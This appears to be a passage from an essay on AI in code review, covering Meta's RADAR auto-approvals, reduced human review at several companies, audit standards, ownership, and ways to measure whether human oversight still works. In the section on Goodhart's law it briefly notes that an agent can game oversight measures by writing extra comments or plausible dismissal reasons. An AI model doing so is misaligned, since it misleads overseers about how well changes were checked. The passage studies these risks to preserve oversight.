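The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. The safe categories include formatting, documentation, added tests, and refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The risky categories include logic errors, security holes, performance problems, and large structural changes. The AI reviewer can accept a change only if it places every edit in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the AI reviewer is right at a confidence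 of 8.

Changes from AI sources merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the delay gives people causal power, but no knowledge of the change unless somebody opens it. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so most are likely to pass unread unless Meta assigns people to read them.

A human author whose change passes can merge at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. This deferred review can still teach the colleague how the code works, but the colleague can object only after the code is part of the product and the author has moved on to other work. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether the deferred review is needed at all. Authors can always choose to wait for a person to review the change before merging.

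### Safe review or safe changes

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes at Meta and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues conclude that layered automation can reduce review bottlenecks without compromising safety in production.

The incident rate is impressive, but RADAR chooses changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its AI reviewer adds nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk score performs, in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 100,000 changes that cause 100 incidents, it gives the following rates:

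| | Riskiest 10% | Remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Incidents | 60 | 40 |
| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 6 | 0.44 |

The remaining changes have a rate 13.5 times lower than the flagged ones, before RADAR's AI reviewer has read any code.

This does not fully explain the fiftyfold difference, because Meta compared RADAR's changes with all others, not just the riskiest. Suppose RADAR took half of the remaining 90% at random. It would handle 45,000 changes with 20 incidents and leave 55,000 changes with 80 incidents, so its incident rate would be only 3.3 times lower. But RADAR is far more selective. It also excludes sensitive code, admits only runbooks without a recent incident, and accepts mostly edits such as formatting and documentation. Together these filters could plausibly account for most or all of the difference. The smaller gap in reverts fits this explanation,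 since the model behind the score mainly predicts incidents and should be better at filtering out incidents than reverts.

Adams and colleagues calculated the incident and revert rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. Some of those may have merged later with a person's approval, but others may never have merged and so could not have caused an incident. If every incident and revert came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, and the comparison group contained only merged changes, RADAR's incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the comparison group's, and its revert rate a little over half. Those would still be good results, but the advantage in reverts would be much smaller than reported.

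Domain experts examined the incidents by hand and, according to a footnote in the paper, deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught them, in which case requiring human review would not have prevented them. But this is hard to judge in hindsight, and the paper doesn't describe how the experts reached their conclusion.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse, but they report only overall revert and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after. They give the approval rate under the new threshold, 60.31%, but not under the old one. Readers therefore can't tell how many more changes RADAR approved, or whether the additional ones were as safe as the rest.

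Adams and colleagues write that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%. They also report a 35% fall in the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review. Some of the gain may come from selection, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and simple changes usually close faster anyway.

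If the changes RADAR merges rarely cause harm, Meta can reasonably spend its reviewers' time elsewhere, and the reason for the low incident rate may not matter much. The reason matters when a team wants to go further, for example by letting the AI approve riskier changes or by copying the AI reviewer without the filters. RADAR's results give little support for either step. A smaller company may also lack what the filters need, such as a long record of incidents to train a risk score on.

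The results also leave out what people learn from review. Adams and colleagues call the trade-off between efficiency and spreading knowledge "currently favorable" and mention a network analysis, but do not report its results. They may be right about dead code and formatting, where a colleague has little to learn, though they acknowledge that the balance could shift as RADAR handles more kinds of change.

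### How much human approval to keep

Some people would drop human review altogether. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, took this position in 2026. StrongDM, a security software company, adopted the working rule that people should neither write nor review code, which it set out in *Software Factories and the Agentic Moment* (2026). Its team instead describes what the software should do in scenarios, and keeps these outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot tailor their work to them. The team also tests the software against imitations of outside services such as Slack.

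Running the software thousands of times may reveal more than a tired person's glance at the code, because reviewers miss many defects, comment mostly on tidiness, and can't read code as fast as agents write it. But scenarios can miss problems that nobody thought to test for, just as Priya's tests all passed because nobody had thought of time zones. Someone reading the code can stumble on such a problem. Passing the scenarios is also weak evidence that people will be able to understand the program when they have to change it or repair it in a hurry.

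OpenAI has tried a less absolute version. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how agents wrote all the code for an internal product, about a million lines in five months. People could review PRs but did not have to, and agents came to do almost all of the reviewing. The team kept few checks that could block a merge, reasoning that fast agents can correct mistakes quickly, while waiting holds up a lot of work. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what can go wrong. Someone can fix a broken button in an internal tool within the hour, but if Priya's shop charges ten thousand customers the wrong price, fixing the code quickly does not refund them or restore their trust.

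The team behind Claude Code varies human review by risk, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. A classifier decides whether each PR needs approval from no one, one person or two, and changes to some files always need a person's approval. Open findings from the AI code review or the separate security review block the merge. New features go first to Anthropic's own employees, behind a switch the team can turn off, and then to customers in stages. The team wants most PRs to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

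Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise way to find out what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team therefore tries to minimise human time and uses reverts and incidents as a guardrail, since time saved on review is lost if people spend it repairing the damage. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged PRs more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

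These figures make it unlikely that reduced human review led to a surge of obvious failures. They don't isolate the effect of reduced review, because Anthropic's models and checks may have improved over the same months. The revert rate also omits faults that the team repairs with a further change instead of a revert. The number of reverts can also rise while the share of merges reverted falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have grown by 20%. The share is the better measure of how well the process handles each change, but users experience the total number of failures.

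Several layers of AI review may also provide less protection than they appear to. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, which also wrote most of the code. If the writer and the reviewers share a wrong assumption, such as that a database stores local times, adding another reviewer of the same kind may not help. In paddo's own logs, a different model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes it reviewed after Claude had passed them. But these results come from one person's work, and the changes may have been unusually difficult. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

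By contrast, many people want a human to check everything. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers in its *Top 10* (2025) to read and fully understand all the code they submit, including code from AI, and holds them responsible for it. This advice applies to whoever submits the code, so a team could follow it without a second reviewer, but it would still rule out StrongDM's approach. The reasoning is that AI-written code can look right and still contain a security hole, and people who do not understand their code can't judge whether an AI reviewer has missed one.

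A rule that a person must approve every change is simple to explain and hard to evade by relabelling risky work as routine. However, it doesn't ensure that the approver reads the change. Reviewers with too many pull requests may approve out of habit. If a team requires human approval for two hundred trivial changes a week, reviewers may review less carefully the three changes that could cost the team money.

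The evidence for reducing human approval is strongest for narrow, repetitive changes that are easy to undo and come from a source with a good record. It is much weaker for changes that could lose data, move money, expose private information or alter the rules by which agents work. For these changes, one undetected mistake can outweigh the benefit of many hours saved on review, so a low average incident rate is little reassurance. A classifier can help sort changes into these groups, but a fixed list of files that always need human approval protects the team when the classifier is wrong.

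### Standards that require a second person

Organisations that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard when deciding who may approve a change. If they review custom code manually before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know secure coding practices, and management must approve the change. The standard also allows automated review, but a company that replaced its human reviewers with an AI would have to show its assessor that the new process meets the standard's other requirements, including documented approval by authorised parties.

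SLSA is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. At the highest level of its source code requirements, two trusted people must agree to each change to a protected branch. This is meant to stop one dishonest employee, or someone using a stolen account, from slipping malicious code into a product. An AI reviewer might spot such code, but its approval would not count as the second trusted person's.

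The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to maintain controls over their financial reporting. It does not mention code review, but auditors commonly expect that no one person can both write and release a change to a financial system. Meta keeps such code out of RADAR, even though it is willing to automate hundreds of thousands of approvals elsewhere.

These rules protect against fraud and tampering as well as ordinary mistakes, so an AI reviewer's record at finding bugs is not enough to decide whether it can replace a person. Before changing the setting, a team under such a standard should ask its auditor whether an AI approval counts. It should also check who is behind each approval. If Priya can approve a change that she asked an agent to write, the record may show two parties although only one person was involved.

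### Who is responsible after the merge

An approval also helps determine who will deal with the code later. Rahman and colleagues distinguish between correctness and reviewability. A PR is reviewable if it gives reviewers enough context, evidence and access to an accountable person to make their effort worthwhile. Reviewers can struggle with a correct change if nobody explains why it is needed, but easily review an unfinished one whose author states what is missing and asks for advice.

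The term "reviewability debt" refers to the work that falls on reviewers when AI-written code arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or an owner. If Priya submits a change she can't explain, Tomas has to reconstruct its purpose, test it himself and perhaps maintain it after it merges. An AI reviewer can take over part of this work, since it can run tests and summarise the code. But it can't supply Priya's reason for the change if she never recorded one, or agree to be on call when the code fails.

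Responsibility for a change is therefore separate from the effort of reviewing it, and open-source projects often treat it that way. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes of AI policies in popular GitHub projects, which found that 78% of the policies permitted AI-assisted contributions and 51% required contributors to disclose them. Some projects allow AI assistance only if the contributor agrees to understand, check and maintain the result, so a maintainer who accepts the code can hold the contributor to that agreement.

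Stricter conditions can also keep people out. Afroz and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, combined a survey and interviews with data from 294 repositories, and estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. They also described defences that projects use to protect reviewers' time, and these defences can conflict with the openness of open source. A newcomer who used AI carefully may find it harder to get a first change accepted because others submitted code they had not read.

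Wang reports that the Claude Code team holds whoever merges a change responsible for it, under the motto "You land it, you own it". The author and the people on call watch the change after release. This makes clear who is responsible even when no colleague approved the PR, but it leaves the owner without a second person who feels answerable for the code, as a reviewer who approved it might. An owner who has merged thirty AI-written changes in a day may also know too little about any one of them to repair it quickly.

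A team has to name an owner in advance for changes that a bot writes and an AI approves, because an owner cannot be identified from the PR. The natural candidate is the person who set up the task or the approval rule. If a RACER runbook deletes code that turns out to be in use, the engineer who maintains the runbook is best placed to stop it, undo its other changes and decide whether it may run again.

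## Measuring whether human oversight still works

An approval rule determines who must sign off on a change, but not how closely they look at it. If Tomas approves Priya's discount-code fix, the record looks the same whether he read all fifteen lines, only the AI comment, or nothing at all. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the approval suggests that he had the causal power to stop the merge, but it is little evidence of his epistemic access.

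The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of a similar problem in recruitment, in which a manager clicks to reject every candidate an automated system has marked "red". The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person made the final click.

Many approvals in code review come without a comment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier studies of pull requests (PRs) that found a comment-free rate of 64.7% and a rate of 18% for the stock reply "looks good to me". At the company He and colleagues followed, about half of PRs received a human approval without a comment, and this share held steady while each reviewer's load doubled. Some of these approvals probably followed a careful reading that found no problems, so the team needs other evidence to judge whether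 oversight is working.

### What everyday records can show

The adoption rate of AI comments is easy to collect but is an ambiguous measure of oversight. It rises when the AI reviewer improves, but also when code authors start accepting all its comments without checking them.

Dismissals are more informative, provided people give reasons that a colleague can check. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents had dismissed or flagged unhelpful AI comments. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, advises organisations to log each time a person overrides an AI decision, with the reason. But a dismissal log doesn't record problems the AI missed, and a code author in a hurry can have an AI write the reasons. A team could have a second person judge twenty dismissed comments and twenty accepted ones each month. The sample should include accepted comments because the log omits wrong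 advice that everyone followed.

When the AI reviewer can approve or block changes, the team can also count how often people overrule it. Overrulings show that people are able and willing to disagree, but their number also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 verdicts in a year, 50 of them wrong, and people overrule 40 of the wrong ones. The next year it is wrong only 20 times and people overrule 16. Overrulings have fallen by 60%, yet people still correct 80% of the errors. If the AI had made 50 errors again, 16 overrulings would mean that people missed about two thirds of them. The count is only informative if somebody independently judges a sample of the verdicts, including those that nobody challenged.

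To monitor reviewers' attention, a team can also track whether they approve changes more often as they gain experience with AI-written code, as Yu and colleagues did, but a rising approval rate could reflect justified trust or carelessness. Yu and colleagues suggest inspecting changes a second time when they come from a long run of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their own trend next to data on later defects. However, a careful reviewer who rightly approves 95% of PRs has a 36% chance of approving any given twenty in a row, so a long run is a reason to recheck a few of the changes, but it isn't evidence of a fault.

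The number of human comments per change measures visible engagement. It falls if reviewers stop reading, but also if the code improves or the AI reviewer has already made the obvious points. Some comments don't evaluate the code, and Duma and colleagues recommend counting instructions to AI agents separately. They also tried to distinguish remarks such as "LGTM" (looks good to me) from real criticism, but gave up because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

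The choice of denominator can change the result. A reviewer who leaves one comment on every PR will comment 43% less per line if the typical PR grows from 35 lines to 61. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found lower rates of human review for AI-assisted PRs in open-source AI projects, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors instead of counting every PR equally. A few prolific contributors can therefore dominate a team's average. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments and found their styles too individual for any single measure to track, so it makes more sense to compare reviewers with their own past than with one another.

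Active reading time can capture a careful review that leaves no comments. Meta (2022) adopted this measure when it still required a review of every change and wanted to shorten the wait. Its engineers feared that pressure for speed would encourage rubber-stamping, so they also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and would have treated a sharp fall as a warning. One feature, which offered reviewers another change as soon as they finished one, raised daily review actions by 17%. Rubber-stamping could also raise that number, so it is useful to track reading time alongside it.

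But reading time doesn't reliably show whether a reviewer understood the code. A reviewer may leave the page open over lunch, or finish quickly because a good summary explains the change. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a GPT-4 review took at least as long as those without AI and found no more of the planted problems, so a team that measured only reading time would have seen nothing wrong.

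Defects found after the merge are closer to what the team cares about, but they arrive late and have many causes. Mockus and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an earlier study with data from Google's Chrome browser. Statistical models without review measures explained later defects at least as well as models with them. Earlier defects, module size and authorship mattered most. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had a history of defects, so a team could easily blame the lack of discussion for bugs that came from defect-prone files.

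Outcome measures can also conflict, as defect counts and revert rates did for the self-reviewed changes that Maddila and colleagues studied at Meta. Attributing a defect requires investigation. For each serious defect, a team can check whether the fault was visible in the PR, whether the AI flagged it, and whether a person dismissed the flag. The team may learn more about its reviewing from ten such investigations than from a year of revert rates.

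### Tests that supply the missing denominator

Everyday records show which defects people found, but not how many there were to find. Three kinds of test help with this.

The easiest way to check whether oversight still works is to hide the AI comments on a random share of PRs until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Suppose a team does this for 20 of its 200 PRs in a quarter, and the AI made 12 correct and important comments on them. If the reviewers found five of those problems themselves, their unaided rate is 42%. They can then deal with the other seven before the merge, so the test adds little risk. PR authors would have to skip any AI pre-review of these PRs, since otherwise they would already have fixed the problems. The test covers only defects that the AI can find. Reviewers also know that the comments are hidden and may read more carefully than usual, so the test measures their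 ability rather than their usual performance.

Medical researchers have used similar comparisons to see whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. In colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study included only procedures done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

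A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
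| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with any rate between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so even 5,000 procedures do not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Code review has no comparable study, but a team could copy the design by switching off AI comments for a few weeks each year.

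A second, independent review shows more about reviewers' normal behaviour. The team picks merged or nearly merged PRs at random, and another person reviews them without seeing the first review or the AI comments. Otherwise, both people may follow the same hints. Suppose the first reviewers found 12 serious defects in the sample, the second reviewers found 10, and 6 were the same. The first reviewers caught 6 of the 10 defects that the second reviewers found, which suggests a catch rate of about 60%. If so, the sample contained about 20 defects, and the two reviews together missed 4 of them. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but both will tend to miss the hardest defects, so the true number of defects is probably higher and the catch rate lower.

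In the third test, the team plants defects. Airport security runs a similar test every day. Screeners would otherwise almost never see a weapon, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of real bags, record whether the screener notices, and give feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

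Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners detected 88% of the weapons projected into X-ray images. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for weapons placed in bags and 65% for weapons placed among loose items in trays. Screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, which would make a high score weak evidence that they can detect real threats.

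Planted defects can look artificial. Reviewers will notice a strange error in otherwise tidy code, or a PR with no task behind it. Defects from the team's own past incidents are more realistic, as long as nobody who remembers them takes part. The team should agree to the exercises beforehand, keep the PRs where nobody can merge them, and tell reviewers what was planted immediately afterwards. It can test for errors of omission by planting defects that the AI reviewer misses, and for errors of commission by adding a plausible but wrong AI comment. The ICO suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

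An exercise with planted defects also needs clean changes, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every defect. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), different AI models acting as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes.

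### How many defects a team would need

Suppose a team's reviewers catch 60% of planted defects, and the team wants to know if that rate falls to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a fall of that size. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual approximation for the number of defects needed in each period:

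n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

A team that tests five defects a month would need 34 months for the first period and another 34 for the second. By then its AI reviewer, code and staff would all have changed. Larger falls are much easier to detect:

| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Defects needed per period | Time per period at five a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 380 | almost 6½ years |
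| 45% | about 170 | almost 3 years |
| 30% | about 40 | 8 months |

The calculation assumes that each defect is a separate trial. If a team plants three defects in every PR, a tired reviewer may miss all three, so those defects provide less information than three in different PRs. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between defects in the same PR, the team would need about 40% more defects, or roughly 240 per period. Kwon (2026) had this problem in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, which compared four versions of an AI review process on the same eight cases. An apparent advantage in finding planted defects disappeared after a correction for such clustering. With so few cases, even five wins and no losses would not have been significant at the 5% level. Kwon concludes that the effect was "not observable with this design", which leaves open whether there was one.

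Ten similar teams could collect 170 defects in under four months by pooling their results. The pooled rate could hide a collapse in one team's reviewing, but a single team can detect a change that large from its own results. A small team can also use its exercises mainly for practice and discussion. It can learn something useful without a significance test, for example when four people in a row overlook the same missing permission check.

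### Asking people what review still does for them

Catch rates say nothing about whether review still teaches people, spreads knowledge or earns them recognition. Surveys can cover this if they are short enough for people to keep answering. A team could repeat four statements every quarter, have people agree or disagree on a five-point scale, and occasionally check the answers against something observable:

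| Function | Statement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "In the past month, a colleague noticed something I did well in my code or a review." | Whether review threads ever contain specific praise |
| Mentoring | "In the past month, I learned something from a colleague during a review." | Whether newcomers discuss comments with the people who wrote them |
| Shared responsibility | "If a change I approved caused an incident, I would feel partly answerable." | Whether approvers help to repair changes that fail |
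| Understanding | "I could explain how the checkout works without asking an AI." | Whether someone other than the author can explain a recent change |

Survey questions should ask about each function of review separately, because the functions can change at different rates. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of the respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed, while opinion on its value for understanding the codebase was almost evenly divided. A single question about learning would have hidden this difference. Respondents also had to compare the present with their memory of work before AI. A team that starts asking now can instead compare answers collected at different times.

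Some related ideas have validated scales. Amy Edmondson's seven-item scale measures psychological safety, the belief that people can speak up in a team without being punished. May, Gilson and Harter developed measures of the three conditions in Kahn's theory of engagement, including how meaningful people find their work. There seems to be no established scale for social validation or collective accountability in code review, so a team's own questions about them are only a rough guide. Newman and colleagues have published their questionnaire, so a team can at least compare its answers with those from a large company.

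In a team of eight, one person's change of mind moves a survey result by 12.5 percentage points, and a manager can often guess who gave which answer. The answers are most useful for starting a discussion. If three people say they could not explain the checkout code, the team can arrange for one of them to review the next change to it.

### When a measure becomes a target

People who know that a number will affect their pay or standing have a reason to improve it, whether or not the work improves. This is often called Goodhart's law. One developer told Newman and colleagues about needing "to merge 3 PRs a week" for a performance review. The researchers warn that AI makes measures such as lines of code and PR counts trivial to game. Most measures of oversight can be gamed too. An agent can write extra comments or plausible reasons for dismissals, a reviewer can leave a page open without reading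 it, and reviewers with a quota for overruling the AI would raise pointless objections.

A target can also do damage without cheating. He and his colleagues checked whether developers at the company with the doubling target had inflated their PR counts, and found little sign of it. The share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, and the growth in PRs was not concentrated in routine maintenance. The developers seem to have produced more real work. But much of the reviewing had moved from people to AI, and the company's measure of success did not reflect that.

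Rankings of individual reviewers also depend on chance. Suppose every reviewer catches 60% of planted defects on average and each gets ten a year. About one in six will catch four or fewer, and another one in six will catch eight or more. A manager who saw these scores might send one person for retraining and praise another, although they are equally good. The difficulty of the code also affects the ranking, since someone who reviews payment code will probably miss more than someone who reviews help pages. Airports can set individual minimums more fairly because their screeners see far more test images, though a minimum score also gives screeners a reason to look for flaws that identify an image as a test.

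Keeping all of this out of performance reviews also has a drawback. Reviewing takes time away from an engineer's own code, and if only merged PRs count towards promotion, engineers will put their effort into those. Newman and colleagues recommend making review work visible and citing it in evaluations, using several measures instead of one. A team could do this by reporting catch rates and survey answers only for the whole group, and judging individuals on examples of their reviews. Tomas's manager could then give him credit for asking whether marketing had promised customers a week's grace, a question that would count no more than a remark about spacing if the manager only tallied his comments.

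## What a design framework has to settle

A team's decisions about AI comments, approvals and measurements depend on one another. For example, if the team lets the AI reviewer approve small changes, colleagues will read less of the code. The team then needs another way to spread knowledge of that code, and a way to notice if allowing these approvals was a mistake. A design framework is a set of principles, questions or planned steps for considering such decisions together. The older frameworks relevant to code review come from research on automation and the organisation of work, while the newer ones address AI review directly.

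### How far to automate each task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. They distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. In code review, these correspond roughly to collecting the relevant files and tickets, looking for defects, deciding whether to approve a change, and merging it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For decisions, the scale has ten levels, from no help at all to a machine that acts alone and ignores people. Most AI review falls in the middle:

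| Level | What the machine does | Example in code review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | An AI comment recommends calling the billing function |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The author applies the AI's replacement lines with one click |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects within a limited time | Meta's RADAR merges some AI-written changes after a delay |
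| 7 | Acts, then informs people | Anthropic's PR Steward edits a change, then posts a comment about it |

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Designers should therefore first ask how a proposed level of automation would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. By this reasoning, a team could let a reliable AI search the whole codebase for every change to its login system, but leave approval to people because a mistake there could do serious harm.

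The levels describe formal powers, which can differ from what happens in practice. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes level 5 close to level 7. The scheme also centres on an operator and a machine, whereas code review involves at least two people. If the AI reviewer tells Priya about the billing function before Tomas does, Tomas's workload falls and his awareness of the code may be unchanged, so this would probably count as an improvement under the scheme. A designer using it would have no reason to ask what the two colleagues have stopped learning from each other.

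### Designing the work along with the tool

Research on socio-technical design considers the group first. In 1976 the British social scientist Albert Cherns published a list of principles for designing work and technology together. They include that people should deal with problems close to where they arise, which favours pre-review, and that rewards should match the behaviour an organisation wants. A company that asks for careful reviews but promotes people for merged PRs violates the second principle. Cherns also thought that a design is never finished, so the people who work under it should keep revising it.

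His principle of minimal critical specification is harder to follow with AI. It advises designers to specify only what is essential and let people work out the rest. For example, a team could require two people to understand every change to the login system without prescribing how they do so. But an AI reviewer needs written instructions, so a team that adopts one is likely to write down far more than its members would need themselves.

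In 2011 Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville reviewed several decades of such methods and asked why so few engineers used them. They found that the methods were more useful for criticising existing systems than for deciding what to build. The methods also aimed both to improve people's working lives and to meet the organisation's objectives, which can conflict. Their supporters had not agreed on what counted as success. The company that told its engineers to double their merged PRs faced the same conflict, since output rose while colleagues reviewed a smaller share of the PRs. A framework that lists both aims without ranking them would not have helped the company decide what to do.

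### Frameworks for AI review

In *Support, Not Automation*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) consider how AI could support each of the ten reasons for code review that Bacchelli and Bird recorded at Microsoft. In their design, a central language model coordinates smaller agents that collect information from tests, documentation and task lists. The system gives a summary to people who only want to keep up with the team's work, and helps in-depth reviewers understand the change and word their comments. People still decide whether to approve, reject or revise the code. Heander and colleagues argue that this keeps developers accountable and protects shared ownership, because a bug is no longer the code author's fault alone.

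The design is a proposal. According to *For the good of the code reviewer*, published by LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, the group's next step is to build small systems and test them in industry. The tests particularly need to cover the agents' support for reviewers, which would include marking code that might contain a defect and suggesting comments. This resembles the GPT-4 reviews that concentrated developers' attention on the places GPT-4 had mentioned, an effect that leaving the decision to a person does not prevent.

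Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, reach similar conclusions from a survey that now covers 327 studies. They want explicit human sign-off for critical architectural changes, and AI that teaches junior developers by explaining its reasons and asking questions. They disagree with Heander and colleagues, who think that knowledge transfer requires people to do the reviewing themselves. Yang and colleagues expect tools that explain whole codebases to take over general knowledge sharing, which would free reviewers to teach skills.

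The disagreement is about whether being able to look something up is as good as knowing it. For a developer making a routine change, it may be. But if the checkout fails at night, the team needs someone who already knows how it works and whom colleagues know to call, and a tool that explains the code does not give them that person.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed framework, which has five stages: creating the PR, adding automated analysis, choosing reviewers, reviewing with AI, and a retrospective that records what the team learned. People check the results along the way because an early error can spread. In one example, an AI describes a change to users' permissions as routine business logic. The system then recommends a general backend engineer instead of a security expert, and the reviewer misses a vulnerability.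 The developer is supposed to correct the description before submitting the PR, but Kamalı and colleagues concede that developers may accept a convincing description without checking it.

Kamalı and colleagues have not built or tested the whole system, and some of its parts don't fit together well. They give people sole authority to merge, but also suggest a "fast lane" in which a documentation fix passes with automated validation. It is unclear whether a person would approve such a fix. Another agent would rate the usefulness of comments as reviewers type them, and an organisation could let it block those it rates as useless. That might stop a junior engineer from posting "I don't follow this part", when the comment would have started a useful conversation.

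Alami and colleagues conclude from their interviews with engineers that AI should be a supportive partner that reduces mental and emotional effort, while people remain accountable and peer review keeps its social meaning. A policy based on this principle would require a colleague's sign-off even when the AI finds no problems, and would give newcomers a human mentor as well as AI explanations. But a team with too few reviewers to do both could not use the principle to decide whether to give up the sign-off or the mentoring.

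### Eight questions for a policy

Together, the frameworks and their gaps suggest eight questions that a complete policy has to answer.

1. *Which functions of review must it protect?* The cheapest way to find defects may teach nobody anything, so the team has to rank its aims. Kamalı and colleagues cite research by Feng and colleagues that found mentoring in about 27% of open-source PRs. A team could lose this without noticing if it never listed mentoring as an aim.
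2. *Which tasks does the AI take, and when?* "We use AI for review" could mean that it gathers files, looks for defects, approves changes or merges them. The policy should cover each separately.
3. *Who answers for each comment and each merge?* Kamalı and colleagues propose permanent records that link every AI judgement to the person who authorised its use. That person also needs enough time, knowledge and power to oversee it, or the record will only show whom to blame.
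4. *How do people settle disagreements?* An author may reject an AI finding, two colleagues may disagree about whether it matters, or a reviewer may want to merge despite a finding that blocks the PR. The frameworks for AI review offer little guidance on who decides.
5. *How do people learn what the AI did?* Reviewers want to know whether the author understands the code, and authors want to know whether a colleague wrote the comment they are reading. An auditor needs a record of who approved what. A single "AI-assisted" label does not serve all of them.
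6. *Who maintains the AI's instructions?* Kamalı and colleagues would use people's corrections to update a project's instruction file, and Yang and colleagues would have the system learn continuously from the comments people accept or reject. Automatic learning could reinforce careless acceptance, so a person should approve each change to the instructions.
7. *What brings back fuller human review?* Kamalı and colleagues suggest one trigger, a PR too large for the model to read reliably. Others could be a serious incident, a new model or the departure of someone who knew the code.
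8. *How does the team revise the arrangement?* Yang and colleagues propose a demanding test. An AI tool should reduce total review time, including the time people spend checking its output, without letting more defects through.

Another AI may not be able to carry out the revision reliably. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of 2,604 bot comments in which two automated methods of judging usefulness agreed with developers' labels only 44% to 62% of the time. The developers' labels reflected technical quality and also their organisation's priorities, which a model cannot get from the code alone.

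### A payments team writes its policy

Suppose eight engineers maintain a service that takes card payments. Two of them, Ruth and Karim, know the authentication code, which checks who is logging in. Deniz, a junior engineer, joined three months ago. The team agrees on these terms:

- Review protects customers' money first, shared knowledge of the code second, and speed third.
- Except for formatting fixes, authors run the AI reviewer before requesting a review. They fix each finding or dismiss it with a one-line reason. Colleagues see the dismissed findings only after recording their own comments.
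- Anyone who posts a comment must be able to defend it. The author of a change and everyone who approved it share the work of repairing it.
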